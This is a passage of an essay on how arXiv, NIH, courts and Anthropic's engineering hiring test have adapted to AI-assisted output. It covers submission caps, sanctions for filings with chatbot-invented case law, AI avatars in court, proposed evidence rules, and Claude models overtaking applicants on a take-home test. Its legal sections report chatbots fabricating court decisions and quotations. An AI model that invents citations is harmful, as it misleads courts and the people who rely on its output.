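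Research on how much AI raises output suggests that we should expect growth below the cap. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025, in *Science*) analyzed about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and SSRN, which is mostly social science. The researchers checked each manuscript for statistical signs of AI assistance and counted an author as an adopter from the first one that passed a threshold. They then compared adopters' submission rates before and after that date with those of similar authors who hadn't adopted.

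Output rose by about a third among adopters on arXiv, and by more than half on the other two servers. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that the increase ranged from 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. It was largest for researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom had probably spent more of their time than others on writing in English. On these figures, somebody who used to post three papers a year would now post between four and six, while arXiv's cap allows 24.

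These estimates may be too high. An author having a productive year submits more manuscripts, and the detector might flag any of them, so that author is more likely to be counted as an adopter. Comparing adopters with similar authors reduces this problem but can't remove it. On the other hand, the data stop in mid-2024, and the models people use now can do far more of the work.

### Polished prose as a sign of quality

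Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal, which the researchers used as a rough measure of quality. The relationship reversed among AI-assisted papers, where more complex prose was associated with a lower chance of publication. beSpacific's *LLMs’ impact on science* summarizes the result as more papers and better language but a lower publication rate.

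Good writing used to be a sign of good research because both took effort. Someone who could write a dense, well-organised paper had usually spent years in the field, and someone who took trouble over the sentences had probably taken trouble over the data. A moderator with forty papers to get through could use the writing as a quick, unfair but useful guide to which ones needed a closer look. Polished writing now tends to be a sign of weaker research, so each paper takes longer to judge just as more of them arrive.

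More papers don't necessarily mean more findings. For example, a researcher might post four preprints a year instead of three, while the chance that a journal accepts each one falls from 60% to 45%. The expected number of published papers would stay at 1.8, but moderators and referees would have a third more to read.

### Six applications a year at NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, set its cap more than a year before arXiv did. In a July 2025 notice, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead investigators to submit "more than 40 distinct applications" in a single round. It would accept only six applications per lead investigator per calendar year, starting with the September 25 deadline. The cap covers new proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants.

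The cap affects few people. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that 1.3% of applicants sent more than six applications in 2024. Someone who used to send one a year can now send six, so in principle the total could grow several times over without anyone breaking the limit.

NIH counts more carefully than arXiv, though. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), a memo to its research administrators, explains that an application with several lead investigators counts toward each one's limit of six. A team therefore can't get around the limit by taking turns submitting. Its members can still take turns as lead, because NIH doesn't limit how often someone appears as a co-investigator, but they give up the credit and control of leading on the applications they don't lead.

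Under the same notice, NIH will not consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI", or contain sections that are, to be the applicants' original ideas. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. Applicants may use AI for limited help with preparing an application.

NIH wants to pay for researchers' own ideas, but the wording of its notice fits that purpose only loosely. If a scientist thinks of an experiment and has a chatbot write the background section, that section may count as "substantially developed by AI", although the idea is entirely human. Another scientist might ask a chatbot for ten hypotheses, pick one and write it up without AI. That idea isn't original in the sense NIH means, but no software could tell from the text. The notice also doesn't define "substantially". Universities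 have turned the wording into a promise that researchers must make, which at least makes a false answer easier to punish. According to *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, investigators there must certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop any section.

NIH has kept the cap. thesify, a company that sells writing software to academics, notes that the agency's general grants policy of March 2026 includes it and adds education grants to the exemptions. It is harder to tell whether the cap has eased the load on reviewers. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the success rate for NIH's standard project grant fell in a year from 27% to 20% for established investigators and from 26% to 19% for those early in their careers. Those figures don't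 show the cap's effect, because they cover the 2025 fiscal year and the cap first applied to applications that NIH's councils considered in January 2026. NIH had also begun to pay for some grants in a single lump sum, which left less money for others. Lower success rates give applicants who are still below the cap a reason to apply more often.

Researchers who examined 5,700 confidential proposals to NIH and the National Science Foundation, along with 131,000 awards, from 2021 to 2025 found support for NIH's worry about originality. The growing use of language models had led to more generic ideas, often close to earlier projects (Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026)). A cap doesn't address this problem, since an applicant can still submit six generic proposals.

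### Who pays for a cap

The biologist Prachee Avasthi, who disclosed that Claude had organised her first draft, makes the fullest case against arXiv's cap. Avasthi (2026) argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should target them. The cap also restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. A student with five chapters needs three months to post them, or longer if moderators reject one. Because rejected submissions count towards the cap, authors have a reason to hold back anything unusual.

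Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of made-up papers, can get around the limit by rotating submitters. Honest researchers can do the same, and the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do so. A collaboration of 500 physicists could in theory post 1,000 papers a month. Big groups therefore need little more than some coordination to avoid the cap, so it mostly restricts people who work alone.

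Avasthi's deeper objection is that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Researchers who use AI well may get from one result to the next in days, and small or negative results are worth sharing early. This is a good argument against keeping the cap forever, and arXiv has given no conditions for lifting it. It is less persuasive as an argument against having a cap now. When there are too many papers, some have to wait, and before October the people waiting included authors who had submitted only one.

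arXiv could have relied on its old power to restrain individuals, which it still has. But then a volunteer has to decide that a particular colleague is sending too much, and probably defend the decision in a string of emails. September's submissions had already generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about two for every nine papers. A fixed number is cruder and saves the argument.

### Fees, endorsements and lotteries

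A fee would replace some of the effort that once limited submissions. At $10 a paper, October's submissions would have brought arXiv more than $420,000, enough to pay for a good deal of moderation. An honest laboratory with three papers ready could post all of them for $30. But $10 means much less to a paper mill than to a student in a poor country, and much of arXiv's value comes from letting authors post for free. A deposit that arXiv returned when it accepted a paper would be fairer, although it would still penalise authors whose unusual work moderators misjudge.

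Endorsement restricts newcomers, so unlike a cap, it doesn't limit established authors who have begun to post five times as much. The stricter endorsement rule had been in force for eight months when arXiv set its September record. Endorsement does stop people from opening new accounts to escape the cap, as long as endorsers take their job seriously, but it also makes entry harder for people outside universities who don't know anyone to ask.

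Avasthi would rather have authors attach their data, code and a record of what AI did, and let software check whether the statistics can be recomputed and the references exist. Papers that passed would move quickly. This looks like the best long-term answer for research that can supply these materials, but it would work less well for philosophical arguments or theoretical papers with no data.

Funders have a further difficulty because they have to choose between applications, not just screen them. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon studied 12 funders around the world and found that applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, and by 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018.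 Rees and Wilsdon can't yet say how much of this is due to AI. They expect reviewers to face so many good proposals that their choices become largely arbitrary, and they consider bans like NIH's "impossible to enforce". They want funders to judge applicants and their earlier work more than the written proposal, with AI helping to compare records. That would make it pointless to flood funders with proposals, but it would put people without an established record at a disadvantage, including the early-career researchers the Marie Curie fellowships are meant for.

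If the choice among proposals that pass the threshold will be arbitrary anyway, a funder could draw lots. A lottery takes little work to run and treats newcomers equally. Without a limit on submissions, though, it would encourage researchers to submit even more proposals, because each one is another chance to win. With 100 eligible proposals and 20 grants, a researcher with one proposal has a 20% chance of winning a grant, and a researcher with five has a 68% chance of winning at least one. To keep the draw fair, a funder would have to limit the number of proposals per lead investigator, as NIH does.

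## Courts: filings, video appearances and machine-made evidence

Courts can't limit submissions as arXiv and NIH do, because people with a legal claim generally have a right to bring it. Courts instead hold whoever files a document responsible for it. Judges could apply this old rule to lawyers who filed AI-invented case law, but it helps much less with the growing number of lawsuits that are in proper form.

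### What a signature certifies

Every paper filed in an American federal civil case needs the signature of a lawyer, or of the party if there is no lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever presents the paper to the court certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or causing delay.
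- Existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will have after further investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's claims also have a basis in the evidence, or reasonably rest on a lack of information.

The rule contains nothing about how the signer researched or wrote the paper. "Reasonable" is a standard, so a judge can decide what a sensible lawyer would have checked with the tools available at the time.

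In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court applied the rule to a brief researched with ChatGPT. Roberto Mata's lawyers, who were suing the airline Avianca over his knee injury, cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but said that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

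By the test used for the other cases, this broke a clear rule. Like the medical journals' accountability criterion, Rule 11 did not need rewriting, because it concerns who is responsible for a document.

Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, as a Nebraska case shows. In December 2026 the state's supreme court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but said she hadn't used generative AI to write that section. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court never established whether AI had generated them. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

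### Orders that name AI

Some judges still wanted a rule about AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it had drafted. Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. Michael Newman in Ohio banned the use of AI to prepare filings, except for search engines.

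Some of these orders have held up better than others. Newman's exception made sense when search engines returned lists of links, but search engines and legal databases now write answers too. Disclosures under Baylson's rule become less informative as more lawyers use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they had used it at work. Starr's certificate has held up better because it mostly requires what a careful lawyer already had to do.

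In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's. In June 2024 it decided not to adopt one, but reminded lawyers and people representing themselves that they were already responsible for the truth and accuracy of their filings, and warned that using AI would not excuse them.

The court was probably right that the certificate would have added no new duty. The best argument for a certificate is that it warns people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, especially people without lawyers, who are unlikely to have read Rule 11. But warnings haven't solved the problem. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that it has persisted despite judges' orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. A rule can also give the warning without mentioning AI. UNC Law Library's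 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule change that year that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That wording would cover the Nebraska brief whether or not AI produced it.

### Whether sanctions have deterred anyone

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two-thirds come from the United States, judging by October figures that Vaquill, a legal software company, took from the database. Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves.

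The *Mata* fine made headlines around the world, but similar cases multiplied. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 that December, about 90% of them from 2025. By then far more people were using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for fake cases, so the increase doesn't prove that sanctions failed.

Charlotin's quarterly count has fallen more recently, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, not fear of punishment, and he doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may also come from delays in recording cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from his total leaves 944 from earlier years, 232 more than the December 2025 count. He evidently finds many decisions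 months after judges issue them, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

Sanctions should work best on lawyers, who have a licence and a reputation to lose. One federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over fictitious citations (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). People who sue without a lawyer have no licence to lose and often little money to pay a fine, and a fine can't deter those who believe a chatbot's cases are real.

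A falling count may also hide errors that are harder to spot. In a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI to revise it and filed a correction. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Anyone with a legal database can check in seconds whether a case exists, but has to read the case to check whether it has been described correctly.

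### More lawsuits without lawyers

People who represent themselves in court are called pro se litigants in the United States and litigants in person in England. For two decades they brought about 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Their share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). They filed about 23,000 suits a year between 2005 and 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *Spike in Pro Se Filings*, 2026).

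Filing a federal complaint costs $405. The complaint has to explain why the case belongs in federal court and set out enough facts to make the claim plausible, and judges must read it generously if the plaintiff has no lawyer. For most people, the hard part was writing the complaint. That difficulty limited the number of suits, much as effort once limited preprints, but a chatbot removes most of it.

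Shah and Levy found evidence that AI contributed to the increase. It occurred in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a well-organised story, but not in patent or securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise. They also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 filed before ChatGPT, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everybody got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

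The burden on courts has grown faster than the number of cases. Each motion, response, order or hearing adds an entry to a case's docket, the court's running record. By mid-2025, pro se cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, while the number of these cases filed each year had risen by about 80%. So each case now takes more work, and Shah and Levy found that cases weren't ending any sooner.

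AI doesn't seem to help these plaintiffs win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored pro se complaints in civil rights cases, and in a broad group of cases brought under other statutes, on stylistic signs of AI drafting. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest, even though the flagged ones cited far more authorities. This resembles the finding that polished prose no longer indicates a good preprint. The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because people whose claims are too weak to attract a lawyer may be the most likely to use a chatbot.

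Most of these suits are better described as permitted conduct than as letter compliance. The rules on complaints exist so that the court and the defendant know what the dispute is about, and an AI-drafted complaint may explain that more clearly than the plaintiff could have alone. The exception is a litigant who files many motions to wear down the other side, which Rule 11 already forbids.

### The case for letting people use it

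Many people with a good claim can't afford a lawyer, or would pay one more than the claim is worth. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to sue the energy company SSE, and won, after it tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter. A High Court judge has also allowed successful litigants who represented themselves to recover the £1,488 they had spent on an AI legal research tool, treating it as an ordinary cost of bringing a case (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*).

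Cohen-Sasson's data partly support this argument. Plaintiffs who hadn't appeared before in the sample were more common among the AI-flagged complaints, so the surge doesn't come only from a few serial litigants filing more. Represented filings fell by only about 3%, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. Pro se plaintiffs were already losing 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If their success rate stays the same while the number of suits rises, more people will win.

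But a person who files a hopeless case loses the fee and spends months worrying, the defendant has to pay for a defence, and everyone else waits longer. Cohen-Sasson also found that the people behind the surge in filings do not closely match the poorer people whom access-to-justice campaigns aim to help. "More people are walking into court, so it seems like access has gone up," Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, before discussing how the cases end. In Britain, a review reported by Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, found that the justice system was tracking whether AI made it more efficient, but not whether AI helped people with legal problems.

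Judges are looking for ways to limit how much they have to read. In British Columbia, the appeal judge Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Sir Colin Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit for litigants in person to outline their case (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). A page limit wouldn't reduce the number of claims, but it keeps the courts open to everyone. It would probably be only a small burden on honest litigants, because chatbots are good at shortening text.

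Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, thinks AI has changed the "economics of litigation". *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports a proposal that judges respond with costs orders, which make one side pay the other's legal bill. Such orders would make hopeless claims expensive to bring, but they would also deter cautious people with good claims, and people with no money could ignore them.

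### Two AI videos

In March 2025 a New York appeals court gave Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, permission to play a recorded video of his argument. The video showed a younger man who began addressing the judges. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was counsel in the case. Dewald replied that he had generated him with AI, and she had the video stopped within seconds. She told Dewald he should have mentioned it when he applied and that she didn't appreciate being misled. He then argued the appeal himself, and later wrote to the judges to apologise.

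Dewald had permission to play a video of his argument, but the court presumably expected to see him in it. New York, like other states, generally allows only the party or a lawyer to argue a case, so a stranger on the screen naturally looked like a lawyer. Dewald said he had tried to make a replica of himself but ran out of time, and that he had hoped the avatar would avoid his usual mumbling and stumbling. If he had explained this in his application, the judges might have agreed, since oral argument is meant to let them hear the case and question the person making it, and they could still have questioned Dewald.

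Arizona gives crime victims a right to be heard at sentencing, and close relatives can exercise it when the victim was killed. They may speak, write, or submit an audio or video recording. Chris Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, and a jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI likeness of her brother made from photographs and recordings. The likeness first said it was an AI version of him, then spoke words of forgiveness that Wales had written.

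The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and felt the forgiveness was genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had asked for. Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of appeal within hours and expected the appeal court to consider whether Lang had improperly relied on the video.

Neither rule specified what a video could show, so the two were about equally broad. Disclosure partly explains why the judges reacted differently, since Lang knew what he was watching. The jury had also already reached its verdict, so the video could not affect guilt. But Arizona's permission rested on the assumption that a recorded statement would contain the speaker's own words. Wales, who had herself asked for the maximum sentence, was entitled to tell the court what she thought her brother would have said. Hearing it in his voice makes it easy to forget that this was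 her guess, and the judge's remark about genuine forgiveness suggests that he may have forgotten.

In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the Court of Appeal left the attacker's four-year sentence in place but said that police officers should never prepare witness statements this way. The case was one of at least 25 in England and Wales that year involving undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

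### How machine output escapes Rule 702

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, before an expert witness can give an opinion, the side calling them must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule was written on the assumption that expert opinions come from expert witnesses.

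Suppose a shop manager runs a security-camera picture through a facial recognition program, which names the defendant. If a forensic examiner had compared the faces, Rule 702 would apply. But the manager only repeats the program's result, without offering an opinion, and may not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, concluded that Rule 702 "is not clearly applicable" to such evidence. A lawyer who doesn't call an expert could therefore get machine output before a jury with less scrutiny than a person's testimony to the same conclusion would face. That would comply with the letter of Rule 702 but not its purpose, which is to keep unreliable expertise away from juries.

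The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's four tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. After reading the comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 with five clauses:

- Clause (a) repeats the four tests for any "product of artificial intelligence". In the shop case, the prosecution would have to show, among other things, that the picture was sharp enough and that the program was reliable on pictures like it.
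- Clause (b) ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge may accept other proof, such as validation studies that show a low error rate.
- Clause (c) requires reasonable notice to the other side, which may need time to find its own expert.
- Clause (d) exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute them.
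- Clause (e) defines artificial intelligence, in words from a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives".

Clause (b) largely closes the gap, because anyone who wants to avoid calling an expert will usually have to call one anyway. But the expert only has to satisfy the judge before trial, so the jury might still see the output without the expert's testimony. The draft's explanatory note acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine a program, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. The definition in clause (e) may not last as well, because if one AI system sets another's objectives, a lawyer could argue that those objectives are no longer "human-defined".

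### Comments on Rule 707 and its present status

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which argued that lawyers were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The lack of an expert matters most in those cases, because a defendant may go to prison on evidence that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

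Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. It also argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026), presumably because a rule on offering machine output without an expert can look like an invitation to do so. In its note to the new draft, the committee denies any such intention, and clause (b) makes the worry less serious. Other critics expected the rule to cause too many side disputes over admissibility, according to Lexvisio (2026). The new draft may not reassure them, since lawyers could argue at length about which circumstances are "exceptional".

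Others told the committee to wait and see how AI develops. In May 2026 it decided not to send the new draft out for comment until technical experts had discussed it at an October meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Rule 707 is not in force and may never be, so judges who want to test machine output must use the existing rules.

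The committee has instead drafted a rule on deepfakes, meaning fabricated recordings and images, to keep in reserve. It sees no need for the rule now, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey had dealt with the issue. Under the draft, anyone who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Having the text ready is sensible because rules take years to pass and models improve in months, but publishing it for comment and getting it approved would still take up most of those years.

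### Declarations in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, finished its own work on AI in court documents in October 2026. Its final report makes 15 recommendations, and they treat documents differently according to what a court needs from them. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) and Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* set out the main ones:

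| Document | What the court needs | Proposed declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' statements of case and written arguments | Accurate argument that a named lawyer answers for | None |
| Statement by a witness of fact | The witness's own account | That AI did not generate or influence its substance |
| Expert report | The expert's independent judgment | How AI was used, if it generated or influenced the substance |

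The council, like the Fifth Circuit, concluded that lawyers' existing duties are enough, and it rejected a general requirement that they name the tools they use. Witnesses are different because a court can check a citation in a database but cannot check a memory that way. If a chatbot makes a hesitant account sound confident, the judge loses a clue to how much the witness remembers.

The word "influence" will cause some trouble. The Civil Justice Council's earlier consultation paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted transcription and spelling checks, but a witness might also ask a chatbot to put events in order. Solicitors have long helped witnesses do this, although they are supposed to keep to the witness's own words.

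Experts may already lose credibility by relying on AI. In a 2026 family case, a social worker instructed as an expert used Copilot to produce a parenting assessment and other reports, and the judge could not give much weight to the evidence. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the council's working group, has told experts to start disclosing their use of AI now. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) quotes her warning against "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

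A committee still has to turn the recommendations into rules. They don't cover litigants in person, who fell outside the working group's terms of reference, but so many respondents to the consultation raised the subject that the group asked for work on guidance "as a matter of urgency".

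## Anthropic's take-home test for engineers

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used a take-home programming test to hire performance engineers, who make its models run faster on its chips. Applicants could use AI tools as they would at work, so anyone who handed the whole task to Claude broke no rule. Telling applicants to work without AI would have been the simplest precaution, since an employer sets such a test to find out what the applicant can do.

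Tristan Hume, who designed the test, published its history in January 2026 as *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Unlike most of the rule-makers in the other cases, he had thought about AI. He reasoned that longer problems are harder for AI to solve completely, so applicants would need their own skill even with its help. That assumption held for more than a year.

If the test was meant to measure applicants' own skill, those who passed by delegating the work to Claude followed the letter of the rules but not their purpose. But an engineer who leaves a task to Claude because Claude does it better is arguably doing the job well. Hume's problem was that everybody could delegate equally well, so the scores would no longer separate one applicant from another.

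### Fewer clock cycles

Applicants received a slow program for an imaginary chip that Hume had simulated in software. They had to rewrite the program to give the same answers in fewer clock cycles. A cycle is one tick of a chip's clock, and the chip can do only a fixed amount of work in each.

Suppose a program has to add 1 to each of 800 numbers. If it takes one cycle to load each number, one to add 1 and one to store the result, the program takes 2,400 cycles. If each instruction can handle eight numbers at once, it takes 300 cycles. If the chip can also load one group of eight while adding to the previous group and storing the one before that, it takes 102 cycles. Hume's chip allowed both speedups, and applicants chose which to work on first.

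His task was harder to speed up than this because it involved following paths through a branching tree. In the version Anthropic later made public, 256 items take 16 steps each, according to *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the investment firm Paradigm's guide to its leaderboard for the test. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 for each of the 4,096 steps.

The original test lasted four hours to give applicants time to understand the program and build tools for inspecting it. It also contained a bug that they had to find first. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half, and many kept working past the limit because they were enjoying it.

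Hume says the test predicted who would do well. One early applicant scored far above the rest, and soon after joining found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. The test helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team, including several of its best engineers, who came straight from undergraduate degrees and might not have been hired on their CVs alone. This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin, because Hume gives no figures comparing scores with later performance, and Anthropic never saw how the people it rejected would have done.

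### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have scored better by giving the entire task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human solution produced within four hours. The test could still identify the strongest applicants but gave little information about the others.

Hume used Opus 4 to revise the test, finding the point where the model began to struggle and starting version 2 there. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the new starting program took 18,532 cycles, making it eight times faster than the original. Hume also added features to the chip and removed the multicore part of the task, which Claude had already solved.

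Hume also cut the limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks. The shorter limit may have helped the model. He says people keep their advantage on long tasks, and applicants typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem.

Version 2 of the test lasted several months. An unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip could not fetch data any faster. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a trick that got around the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human score.

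The counts Hume published are comparable with version 2. Some come from a test harness, a set-up that lets the model spend much more computing power on the problem:

| Cycles | Result |
|---|---|
| 2,164 | Opus 4, after many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Opus 4.5 in an ordinary session, about equal to the best human score in two hours |
| 1,579 | Opus 4.5, after two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Sonnet 4.5, after many more than two hours in the harness |
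| 1,487 | Opus 4.5, after 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Opus 4.5, after many hours in an improved harness |

The person with the best two-hour score relied heavily on Claude 4, but their solution still took 17% fewer cycles than the one Opus 4 produced alone over many hours, so the test was evidently still measuring something the person contributed. Opus 4.5 closed that gap. Hume's hint makes the ordinary session a slightly unfair comparison, but the harness runs confirmed that the model could beat people in two hours. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Anthropic advertised a similar result when it launched the model. The company has an obvious interest in announcing that its product beats its applicants, but it also released the original test, so outsiders can check the claim.

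### Why Hume rejected a ban

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He expected a ban to be hard to enforce, as Codeforces had found with contestants competing from home. He also thought that if Anthropic still needed human engineers, they should be able to distinguish themselves while using the tools they would have at work.

Others suggested passing only applicants who did substantially better than Claude alone. Hume objected that Claude works too fast. It would start solving the problem while applicants were still reading it. They would then always be trying to understand what Claude had just done, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch. Engineers have a similar difficulty at work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck there, and that even non-technical staff would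 need half their working week to read everything their AI agents wrote.

A much longer test would have favoured people, because in January the fastest human solution written without a time limit was still much faster than Claude's. But few applicants can do several days of unpaid work for an employer, and Hume didn't want to concede that people were better only at tasks lasting more than a few hours.

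### A replacement that failed

Hume decided to write a new problem. He based his first attempt on one of the trickiest tasks he had done at Anthropic, turning the rows of a table into columns on a chip whose memory is split into banks. Each bank can serve only one request at a time, so requests queue for the same bank if the program is badly written.

Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data. Hume hadn't thought of that, and it would not have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then made progress but missed the most efficient solution. Hume nearly settled on this version, but he ran the model once more with a setting that let it think longer, and it solved that version too. He concluded that he had chosen a poor problem, because engineers have struggled with it on many kinds of chip and Claude had probably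 learned from a lot of their work.

Other employers can copy the way Hume checked his test. They can give the newest model the same time limit as applicants, set its thinking to the maximum and tell it what score is possible. Colleagues who didn't write the task should then try it, since a problem nobody can solve is no use either. But most employers can't test unreleased models as Hume could, so applicants may find out before they do that a test no longer works.

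### Puzzles instead of real work

For his second attempt, Hume turned to programming games by the studio Zachtronics. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, players write programs for several small chips that each hold only about ten instructions. His new test is a series of puzzles with a similarly tiny instruction set, and applicants try to solve each one in as few instructions as possible. Applicants may still use AI. Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle he gave it, and colleagues less familiar with the puzzles than Hume could beat it on the test.

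The test supplies no debugging tools. Applicants can add a few lines to print what the program is doing or have an AI build a proper debugger in minutes, and Hume counts that decision as part of the test. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' previous work well. Their later performance at Anthropic would be a stronger check, but it wasn't known yet.

The puzzles work because they are strange, but that also makes them a poor sample of the job. Hume says performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying code that Claude has written. He finds those skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time, and regrets giving up the original test. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have," he writes. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*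 describes the new tasks as work that neither people nor AI have seen before. That slightly overstates their novelty, since an applicant who has played a lot of *Shenzhen I/O* presumably has a head start, even though Hume had wanted to avoid rewarding specialised knowledge.

### Models released since January

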